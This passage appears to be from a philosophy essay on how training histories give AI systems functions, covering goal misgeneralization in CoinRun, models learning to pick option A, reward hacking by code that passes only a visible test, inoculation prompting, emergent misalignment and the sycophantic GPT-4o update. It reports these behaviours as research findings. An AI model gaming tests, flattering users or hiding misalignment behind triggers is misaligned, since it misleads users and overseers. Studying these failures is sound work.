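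Philosophers have proposed several ways of choosing. Neander holds that selection can favour a system only for a sensitivity it has. The frog's visual system never responded to nutritional value, so on her view it represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan looks instead at the conditions that explain how snapping succeeded in the past, and the explanation has to mention food. Nicholas Agar combines the two and says that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau doubt that there is a single right answer for a creature as simple as a frog. These theories concern what the frog's visual state represents, but they disagree about which part of a successful history counts, and the same disagreement arises over the function of a trained policy.

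### A coin that was always in the same place

Researchers can retrain a game-playing program in little more than a day, whereas they can't rerun the evolution of frogs in a habitat where the flies are large and pale. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did such retraining with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The experiment is dated by 2026 standards, since the networks were small and played only arcade-like games. It is still the usual example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how a model can generalise wrongly from its training.

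In CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. The researchers trained their agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game. When the researchers then placed the coin at random accessible positions, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

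Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reported the rates in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 levels with the coin moved, the trained agent collected it in 59.13%. A crude program that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the trained agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

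Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not interchangeable. Their conclusion is also slightly too strong, because the coin may have had a weak influence on the policy. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often than that.

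Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for a moved coin, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication from the following year, spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

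Langosco and colleagues call the original failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing an unintended goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. To separate the two formally, they ask whether a path is more probable for some goal-seeking agent or for a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the paths are, on average, more probable for a goal-seeking agent than for the device.

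They tested this definition on paths they built by hand in a small grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's, while one that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start had a probability of 0.067. The definition concerns only outward behaviour, so a policy can meet it without containing any representation of a goal.

### Getting the coin or moving right

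The trained behaviour had at least three effects in CoinRun: it moved the figure right, brought it to the coin, and brought it to the end wall. Sober's distinction rules out reaching the wall as the selected effect, because the wall stood beside the coin and contributed nothing to the reward. But it doesn't rule out moving right, because the agent got the coin by moving right.

One answer is that the behaviour's function is getting the coin, because that effect directly caused the reward. The game's code rewarded the agent for touching the coin, so reaching the wall in a training level with the coin removed would have earned no reward. This answer has the advantage of agreeing with what the designers wanted, and it implies that an agent that runs past a moved coin is failing to do what its behaviour is for.

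The answer has the odd consequence, however, that two identical networks can have different functions. Suppose a second laboratory trains the same starting network on the same levels with the same random choices, but its code rewards the agent for reaching the spot at the far right, whether or not a coin is there. Since the coin is always at that spot in training, the two agents receive the same rewards at the same moments and end up with identical weights. If function is the effect that caused the reward, the first policy is for getting coins and the second is for reaching the far right. This difference depends entirely on how the two programs would have assigned rewards in levels that neither agent ever played. The first policy therefore has the function of getting coins even if nothing in it responds to them.

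A defender can accept this. The frog's detector is surely for feeding the frog, among other things, even though it doesn't respond to nutrition, so a thing can have a function it doesn't track. Historical theories also allow identical items to have different functions. Still, this limits the verdict's use, because someone who knows that the policy is for getting coins knows why it was rewarded but can't predict from that what it will do next.

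The other answer starts from what the mechanism responds to. By Neander's reasoning, training could strengthen only a sensitivity that the policy already had. If the policy hardly responded to the coin, its function was to move to the right, past the obstacles, and an agent that runs past a moved coin is working as it should.

To apply this answer, the investigator has to find out what the policy responds to, and her first guess may be wrong. In CoinRun, a natural guess is that the policy is for reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent walk through the wall. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so the policy was for moving right, not for reaching the wall.

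The network had a second part, the critic, which estimated future reward and guided the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the figure was beside the wall, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference to them. So on this answer, two parts of one network can have learned different stand-ins for the coin.

Landau and Keren (2026) similarly argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a network's internal state may correlate with many things, and that correlation alone can't establish which of them it represents. They recommend studying how other parts of the network use the state. The permeable wall is a simple example of going beyond correlation, because it separates two things that always appeared together in training.

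The second answer sets too low a standard for a badly trained policy. It still allows for malfunction, since a damaged copy that ran left would be failing at its function. But a policy that learned the wrong thing could never count as having failed to learn the right one, because its function would be whatever it had learned to do.

Millikan's approach suggests a better way to describe the case. The behaviour was for getting the coin, it did this by moving right, and it succeeded because the coin was on the right. This description separates what caused the reward from how the policy worked, and it states the condition that connected them. Whether a moved coin then counts as an unsuitable condition depends on how much importance we can give to the coin's original position.

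### What decides between two policies that earn the same reward

If moving right and going to the coin earned the same reward, something other than reward must explain why the agent learned one and not the other. Suppose the softmax learner's two actions are complete policies, "go to the coin" and "go right". As long as the coin is always at the end, both earn 1, so *r(a)* − *J* is zero for both and neither score changes. A learner that starts with a 90% chance of going right will still have a 90% chance after any number of average steps.

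Now suppose the coin is in a random place in 2% of the levels, and going right collects it in 55.5% of those, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude program did. Going to the coin still earns 1, while going right earns 1 − 0.02 × 0.445 = 0.9911 on average. If the two policies start with equal scores and the learning rate is 1, the gap between their scores grows by only about 0.0045 on the first step. But the average update always favours going to the coin, and after about 1,400 steps the learner does so 95% of the time. A few levels are enough in this example because only they distinguish the two policies.

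A real network has to develop its policies during training, and it may develop the easier of two policies first. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. Chests were twice as common as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although they could use only half of them.

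Such preferences are hard to predict from first principles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, some with one goal and most with two in succession. By contrast, in tests on 276 pairs of objects, shape generally mattered more to these agents than colour.

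The choices of Brown and Young's agents were consistent. One score per object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often, for about 90% of pairs not used to set the scores. But the scores depended on more than the latest goal. After a second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent ended up pursuing. Two agents whose latest training rewarded them for reaching the same object can therefore go to different objects elsewhere.

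The same result appears in language models, in a setup closer to present systems. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned mathematics problems into 1,266 training questions with four options each, always putting the correct answer at option A. The models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for formatting their answers properly, so solving the problem and just choosing A earned the same reward. The researchers then shuffled the positions of the options in 135 new questions.

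After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, roughly what guessing would achieve. The same model trained with shuffled answers got about 67% right. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a larger model, fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training. All the models had the same questions and the same rule for rewarding answers, so the difference must come mainly from how the models differed before training and which answers each happened to try. Size alone did not predict which models would lose accuracy.

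The small Qwen model could still do some of the mathematics after learning the shortcut. In roughly 29% of its answers, its written reasoning reached the correct number, but it then chose a wrong option, usually A. Mishra and colleagues also gave it a question unrelated to mathematics, with one harmful option and one that involved honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was at A, and in none when it was at B. Swapping the options served the same purpose as the permeable wall, since it showed that the model was choosing by position rather than content. They tested only one such question, so the result shows little about how far the habit spreads.

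*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying condition goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it. The paper proves that training in such an environment can lead to goal misgeneralization, not that it will, which is consistent with the behaviour of the larger Qwen models.

One proposed remedy is to train the agent to minimise its worst expected regret, rather than to maximise its average reward as ordinary training does. Regret is the difference between the best reward available in a level and the reward the agent got. In the two-policy example, going right loses only 0.0089 on average, but it loses the whole reward in any level where it misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the two kinds of training and shows that a policy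 that comes close to the highest average reward can still misgeneralize, but one that comes close to minimising the worst regret cannot.

In the paper's tests on simple grid worlds, existing methods based on regret resisted misgeneralization better than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods also depend on the environment being able to produce levels that reveal the misgeneralization, because going right has no regret if the coin is always at the right.

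### Whether reward is what a trained system pursues

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues from how reinforcement learning works that reward is not the optimization target. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, but the finished policy may not represent reward or try to get it. Turner objects to textbook statements that the agent's job is to maximise reward over the long run, because they encourage readers to confuse what the training process does with the trained system's goals. He also thinks animals are unlikely to learn to pursue a goal such as maximising the expected sum of future rewards.

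Critics reply that the textbook statements are correct when read plainly. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward that encourages good behaviour, and the algorithm looks for a policy that scores highly on it. Researchers would replace an algorithm that didn't find such policies. Training therefore does favour policies that come close to maximising reward, and an intelligent policy will generally be better at that. This reply is right about training, but it doesn't refute Turner's main point, because the CoinRun policy came close to maximising reward on every level like those it trained on and still ran past the coin when the coin was moved.

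Another reply concerns the meaning of "reward". If it means things such as cheese and water, which an animal can trade off against one another, then animals quite plausibly pursue rewards. Turner takes the disputed passages to be about a number, the quantity that a learning algorithm adds up over time, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means. In CoinRun, the coin is an object in the game and the 10 points are a number in the training program. When the coin was moved, the policy's behaviour gave no sign that it was pursuing either.

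The critic in that experiment provides some further support for Turner. Its only job was to predict the number, yet its estimates followed the wall and not the coin. But none of this shows that trained systems never pursue reward. Turner's argument is that we can't conclude that a system seeks reward just because training rewarded its behaviour. It would be just as mistaken to conclude that the system doesn't seek reward. A policy that did could perform identically in training, so it is another candidate that the training record can't rule out.

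### The same behaviour under a different instruction

Recent work on language models separates coinciding effects by changing only the instruction that accompanies the trained behaviour. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, researchers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later without being asked.

The clearest demonstration closely resembles the frog case. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to imitate answers written in Spanish and in capital letters to short mathematics questions. When tested on unrelated questions, the model used both Spanish and capitals. The researchers then repeated the training with the same answers, but added a sentence before each question telling the model that it always spoke Spanish. When they tested it without that sentence,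 it answered in English, often in capitals. When they instead told the model during training that it always capitalised its answers, it later used Spanish with almost no capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. Suppose the model normally gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 in reply to an English question. With the loss −log *p*, training then pushes towards Spanish with a strength of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the push towards them remains strong. This example is simplified, since real training involves many words and many weights. Tan and colleagues say a fuller explanation is needed.

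Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the technique on problems that resemble the corner mark, in a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from examples in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and the rest always had low ones. The researchers reversed this pattern in the test, so a model that relied on mentions of ambience would do badly. Training with an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern, at least with the best wording. Instructions about an irrelevant concept worked much worse.

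The same researchers also trained a model on programs that cheated by returning the one value a visible test required. This is a simple form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task. Telling the model during training to pass only that test reduced cheating afterwards. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

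The wording of the instructions mattered, sometimes unexpectedly. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, this way of choosing instructions failed because none of them drew out any cheating from the model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

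Both papers trained models to imitate examples, so strictly their results concern labels, not reward. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A model that learned to hack its rewards also became misaligned in other ways, a pattern known as emergent misalignment, and inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated both findings in a simple open-source environment, averaging results over four or five training runs per condition.

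*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether a belief could inoculate a model in place of an instruction. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents designed to implant the belief. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted it, yet the later reward hacking still led to wider misalignment. The documents did steer what the model learned when they taught a new association rather than overriding an old one. So getting a model to give the right answers about what its behaviour means isn't enough to inoculate it, and a developer can't assume that two framings with much the same content will have the same effect.

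A model that does well in an ordinary test may still have the unwanted disposition and show it only in some contexts. Tan and colleagues could get misaligned answers from their inoculated models by using certain instructions, including one that said only that the model wrote insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context.

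These experiments suggest that a history of reward can determine what a behaviour was for without determining which disposition the system learned. Cheating on a faulty test earned reward by making the test pass, whether or not an instruction had asked for it. If function is the effect that caused the reward, the policies trained with and without that instruction have the same function, although they behave differently afterwards.

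Someone who thinks that history determines both could object that the instruction is part of the policy's input, so one training run favoured cheating when asked and the other favoured cheating unasked. Those are different behaviours with, perhaps, different functions. This is a good objection to relying on inoculation alone. But it doesn't explain why unrequested cheating should spread to subjects where neither run rewarded anything, and it doesn't apply to the multiple-choice experiment, in which models of different sizes answered the same questions under the same rule and learned different things.

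An investigator with a complete record of the rewards can therefore often work out why a behaviour earned them but still not know what the system will do when effects that coincided in training no longer do. To find out, she needs to observe it in cases where the effects separate, such as a level with the coin halfway along.

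## Assigning functions to language models trained in several stages

Most of the systems discussed so far had one measure of success throughout their training, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has had several. Its developers first train it to predict text, then to give answers that people prefer, and often also to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Anyone who asks what its behaviour is for therefore has to decide which stage determines the answer, and whether the effects that one stage favoured still count after a later stage has changed the weights.

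### What each stage favours

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pre-training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and training raises the probability of the token that did come next. The loss is the same −log *p* as for the X-ray classifier, except that *p* is the probability the model gave to the writer's next token instead of the doctor's label.

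Suppose that in passages of a certain kind, 60% of writers give the capital of Australia as Canberra and 40% give it as Sydney. If the model assigns Canberra a probability *p* and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

The average loss, using natural logarithms, is lowest when the model gives Canberra, the true answer, a probability of 0.6. The loss is then 0.67, compared with 1.85 at a probability of 0.99. Pre-training therefore favours agreement with what people write, including their mistakes. A model that can tell careful writers from careless ones gets an even lower loss, because it can predict Canberra for the careful ones and Sydney for the others.

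*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) divides the next stage, post-training, into instruction tuning and preference tuning. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of responses and say which is better. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred responses more probable without using a separate reward model.

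The idealised mathematics behind both methods is simple. If a share *q* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log(q/(1 − q)). After tuning, the model's odds of giving A rather than B are

new odds = old odds × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β),

where a larger β holds the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of giving the true answer to some question and a 40% chance of giving a false one:

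| Raters who prefer the true answer | Chance of the true answer after tuning, β = 1 | Chance of the true answer after tuning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 39% | 22% |

Tuning a model on raters' preferences makes it more accurate on questions where raters recognise and prefer the true answer, and less accurate where they prefer the false one. Where raters can't tell the two apart, tuning doesn't change the odds of a true answer over a false one. Weakening the constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour increases both the gains and the losses in accuracy.

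Reinforcement learning on checked tasks replaces the rater with a program. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward if the solution passes. This favours solutions that the program accepts. Suppose a model solves a programming task properly 30% of the time, passes the tests by a trick 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean reward is 0.4. By the formula for the softmax learner, the average push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 towards the proper solution and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 towards the trick. Training strengthens both at the expense of failing.

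Developers know that these measures are stand-ins. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book describes post-training as optimising a proxy objective that differs from the one people care about. It draws a parallel with robotics and game-playing, where developers sometimes train a model to predict the environment and then use it to choose actions. A model that predicts better can yield a worse policy, because its training rewarded prediction rather than control.

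### Next-token prediction and its further ends

Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper is the fullest attempt to say what functions these stages confer. They first circulated it in April 2023, revised it substantially in 2025 and published it in 2026. They take up a version of a question Stevan Harnad raised in 1990, which was how the symbols in a computer could be about anything. Harnad argued that a person who knew no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition would only lead to more unknown symbols. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, with long lists of numbers instead of symbols.

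The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) uses teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what an internal state represents depends on its function. In the paper's account, a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

The information condition is the easier one to meet. People who live in the world wrote the text, so it carries traces of what they wrote about. The route is indirect, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from others, and they can still think about it.

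The selection condition is harder to meet because pre-training rewards only predicting the right token. In the 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore separate two levels of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and it succeeds when it gets the token right. An ultimate function is something the model is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, such as describing a real state of affairs accurately. Token prediction is a means to that end, as oxygen uptake is a means to better pasture for Neander's antelope.

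Their main argument is that preference tuning creates ultimate functions that involve the world. They imagine judges who rank pairs of answers only by truthfulness. Tuning on those rankings strengthens internal states that lead to accurate answers, because those states carry information about the facts. Such a state then has the function of tracking the facts, which it can fail to do.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the model as a whole. It argues that a model with only pre-training has the function of predicting the most probable next token, whereas RLHF can give a model the task of producing answers with appropriate meanings, including true answers. RLHF can do this because raters reject bad answers for what they mean, so appropriateness is a cause of the selection, as smallness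 was in Sober's toy, and doesn't merely accompany it.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that pre-training is what made language models impressive, and that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a comparatively small adjustment at the end, decided whether their states were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what explains a model's abilities need not be what gives its states their content. Many simple organisms have states that represent things, and a system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

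That reply is sound, but it leaves open which states preference tuning selects. Suppose pre-training has already given the model a state that tracks capital cities, and the model answers "Canberra" 99% of the time. If that answer earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, the average push towards it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The push would be 0.24 if the model gave the right answer 60% of the time. Feedback therefore barely changes a state that already works, and the state would have existed without any raters. But tuning can change how the rest of the network uses that state. A pre-trained model may continue a careless writer's passage with "Sydney", and after tuning the same model may answer "Canberra" whoever is asking. The argument therefore best supports the narrower claim that tuning gives the model's reliance on such states the function of making its answers true.

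### Whether prediction alone could be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training can sometimes confer functions that involve the world. In a post for the Brains Blog about the published paper, they call this the more tentative of their two arguments and say it is most plausible in formal domains such as board games. A player's legal moves depend on the position on the board, so a model that learns to predict legal moves may develop states that track the position as a means of predicting the next token.

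There is good evidence that such states exist. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict the next move in Othello from the moves before it. They concluded that the models had learned the layout of the board as well as the game. All the models reached up to 99% accuracy on the study's measure, and different models learned very similar features of the board. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, research on models trained on board games also shows that the models' internal representations of the board affect the moves they produce, rather than merely correlating with them.

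Othello is a favourable case, though. The sequence of moves fixes the position completely, so a model can work it out from the text without any trace of a real board. A sceptic can therefore say that the model's internal state tracks a pattern in the sequence rather than a board. Text doesn't fix most facts in this way. For example, what people write about Australia doesn't determine which city is its capital, and some of it is wrong.

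Grindrod argues for the sceptical side with a thought experiment about a body of text that has the familiar patterns but whose expressions have no relation to the world. A model trained on it would plausibly still predict tokens well, and could write new text in the same style. He concludes that if prediction would succeed either way, pre-training alone probably does not give a model a function that involves the world.

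A selected-effects theorist doesn't have to accept that step. The frog's snapping is for getting food even if, in some other habitat, snapping would have spread for a different reason. Function depends on the actual history, and in actual text "Canberra" follows "the capital of Australia is" largely because Canberra is the capital. But the model also lowered its loss by predicting "Sydney" when the writer was mistaken. Its successful predictions all matched what the writer wrote. The facts indirectly explain many of those matches, but pre-training didn't use the facts to judge whether a prediction was right.

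### The world, or what raters believe about it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that even preference tuning does not make language models represent the world. It examines the models by the standards of teleosemantics and finds that they have serious trouble meeting the condition about selection. It concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs as expressed in text and ratings.

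Suppose raters judge answers to 100 factual questions and have correct beliefs about 95 of them. If they always reward the answer they believe, the reward matches their beliefs in all 100 cases but matches the truth in only 95. In the other five, the model gets more reward for a wrong answer than for the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem by imagining judges who rank answers by truth, but real judges can rank them only by what they believe to be true.

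Truth may still have been selected in this example, because Millikan's definition requires only that some of the earlier instances performed the function. If the raters based their beliefs about the 95 questions on checking the facts, then the truth of the answers helped to cause the approval, which caused the reward. Truth was then part of the causal chain, as oxygen was for the antelope. The five errors show that answers could also earn approval without being true.

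The case that a model has the function of being accurate is weaker on subjects where raters can't check its answers. If raters compare two explanations of an obscure disease and choose the more confident one, accuracy doesn't affect the reward, so preference tuning doesn't give the model the function of being accurate about that disease. A single verdict on the whole model would hide this, because the same chatbot could have the function of being accurate about capital cities but only of sounding plausible about rare diseases.

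The conference paper adds that competence in dealing with the world does not require being directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, a model whose states represent human beliefs could still be a good guide to the facts, as long as those beliefs were accurate.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a related view by asking what language models are models *of*, in the way that a map or an economist's equations model something. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate language that their makers construct, rather than the world directly, and that people mostly use them to generate invented examples of that language. On this view, truth matters to a chatbot's output when, and because, its makers count it as part of what makes an answer appropriate.

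Someone could also object that a language model only borrows its connection with the world, first from writers and then from raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the connection runs through people. They say the problem is whether a model's states have meaning of their own, which is a separate question from how they acquired it.

A function derived from something else is still a real function. The pattern on a chameleon's skin has a derived function, and it really is for hiding the animal. But a derived standard has the same limits as its source. Raters who cannot tell a sound proof from a persuasive one cannot select for soundness by their approval alone.

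Cojocariu (2026) makes a more general objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. Coelho Mollo and Millière list five notions of grounding and say that only one, the referential kind, connects a representation to the thing itself. Cojocariu replies that the other four are descriptions of how representations relate to something, and that the pair's account of the referential kind would be one more description. He says language can produce only concepts about grounding. This seems to prove too much. A theory of digestion is also only words, but it can still correctly state what a stomach has to do. Whether a model meets the conditions stated by a theory of grounding is a separate question of fact.

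Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the Brains Blog post, compares language models with PID controllers, simple devices that keep something such as a temperature steady. Engineers choose a controller's settings because those settings guide successful behaviour, and a human judges the success of both controllers and language models. He means the comparison to raise a doubt about meaning, but it is less of a problem for an account of functions, since a controller's settings plainly have a function.

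Later kinds of training depend less on raters. A program that crashes fails its tests, whatever anyone believes about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception, action and success. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot bring about a physical result. People still choose which results to reward, so the standard still comes partly from them, but the feedback no longer depends on a rater's opinion of each answer.

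### What a later stage does to an earlier function

On the view that penguins' flippers are no longer for flying, the most recent selection fixes a thing's function. The last stage of training would then determine a language model's function, which is roughly right for the chatbot as a whole. The model in the table that ended up with a 96% chance of answering "Canberra" would now have an average loss of 1.31 on the original passages, instead of 0.67. If its function were still to predict what those writers wrote, preference tuning, on which its developers spent a good deal of money, would have damaged it.

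"Next-token prediction" is an awkward name for what a finished chatbot does. It still produces one token at a time, each from a set of probabilities, but when it answers a question, there is no existing passage whose next token it is supposed to match. Prediction was the model's proximate function during pre-training, but afterwards its function is to generate text that raters or checkers will accept.

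A model's parts, however, can keep doing the same work through later stages of training. For example, pre-training gives the model states that keep track of grammar. Later stages will probably preserve these states, because an ungrammatical answer would usually lose a rater's approval. The states still track grammar, but doing so now also helps the model produce answers that raters approve of.

Pre-training also limits what the later stages can select. In the formula for preference tuning, the old odds are a factor in the new ones. Suppose pre-training left a true answer with odds of one to a million against a false one. With β at 1, raters who favoured the true answer four to one would raise its odds only to four to a million. In practice the model would almost never produce the true answer, so the raters would rarely get to reward it. "Redirects" is a good word for fine-tuning in this sense,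 because fine-tuning changes which of the available behaviours the model shows.

A function from an earlier stage can also lapse. Suppose developers tune a model to be polite and then train it for a long time only on programming tests, which don't reward politeness. The model may stay polite because no update happens to change this, but on the view that recent selection fixes function, its politeness has started to lose its function. If the developers keep some of the earlier preference comparisons in the training mixture as a precaution, training continues to select for politeness, so it keeps its function.

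An investigator should therefore assign functions to particular dispositions and look for the stage that favoured each one. She can't do this from the final weights alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with the same weights, one that went through both stages and one that reached those weights by a fluke in pre-training. On their account, the states that got their content from preference tuning in the first model lack that content in the second. Developers often save copies of a model between stages, so she can often compare the copies from before and after preference tuning to see which dispositions the raters' approval could have produced.

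### Flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

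In the first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this change and others had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without a fault in either signal. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. Honest criticism scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while flattery scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count half as much as the primary signal, criticism totals 1.2 and flattery 1.05. If they count equally, criticism totals 1.4 and flattery 1.5. Once users' ratings count more than 0.8 times as much as the primary signal, flattery has the higher total and every update favours it.

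OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one on a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation in its release process that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were good. The A/B tests were unlikely to expose the sycophancy because, like the new reward, they mostly measured whether users were pleased.

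If OpenAI's explanation is correct, flattery was a way of earning good ratings, as moving right was a way of reaching the coin, and not just a by-product of the training. The users' ratings selected for pleasing people, and flattery pleased them. By that standard the update did not malfunction, and a model that had given the same users unwelcome criticism would have done its job less well. However, OpenAI only believes this explanation, and it did not describe in either account retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away.

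The ratings were also only part of the training history. The primary signal had favoured other qualities, and the update began from a model that earlier training had made less sycophantic. Insofar as that training gave the model's answers the function of being honest, the flattering answers failed to perform it. The same answer can therefore perform one function and fail at another, and the history alone doesn't determine which matters more. Intended function is a rival standard to the history, and the flattery was plainly contrary to it, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy.

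OpenAI also selected between versions of the model. It released the update partly because users in the tests liked it, so the update's tendency to please people helped explain its release as well as its weights. OpenAI then withdrew the update and restored the earlier version because that version flattered less. From then on, the copies running in ChatGPT were there partly because they were more candid, which had not been true in the same way a week before.

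A false answer that pleases the person rating it needs the same care. Suppose the updated model had falsely told the user that his business plan was excellent. The answer would have succeeded in winning approval but failed by the standard of accuracy, provided that accuracy about such plans had affected the model's earlier rewards. Even then, the states that track a plan's quality may have correctly registered its weaknesses while the rest of the network produced praise. Similarly, the small Qwen model's written reasoning sometimes reached the right number before the model chose option A.

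An investigator could test for this by resubmitting the plan twice, once as the work of a stranger whom the user dislikes and once with no hint of who wrote it. If the model points out the weaknesses when nobody's feelings seem to be at stake, it can detect them, and its training has taught it to withhold them. If it praises the plan every time, it may be a poor judge of business plans, in which case removing the reward for flattery would not improve its judgement.

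## Choosing between training history, intention, use and present role

The flattering update to GPT-4o did what users' ratings had rewarded but OpenAI's guidelines discouraged. Even a complete training record would not show whether it had failed unless we first chose a standard for judging it. Philosophers of technology have argued since the 1980s about what gives a tool its function, and *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini's doctoral thesis from the University of Milan, applies this debate to machine learning. Besides training history, the standard could be what the makers intended, what users do with the system, or what the system does now.

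### What the makers meant

On the intentionalist view, which Manganini describes as the prevailing one, a tool has a function only if somebody intended it to do something. In the strongest version, the maker's intention is enough. A microwave oven is for heating food because its engineers designed it for that. More cautious intentionalists also require, for example, that at least some tools of the kind can do the job. Without that condition, a copper bracelet designed to cure arthritis would be for curing arthritis, even though no bracelet can cure it.

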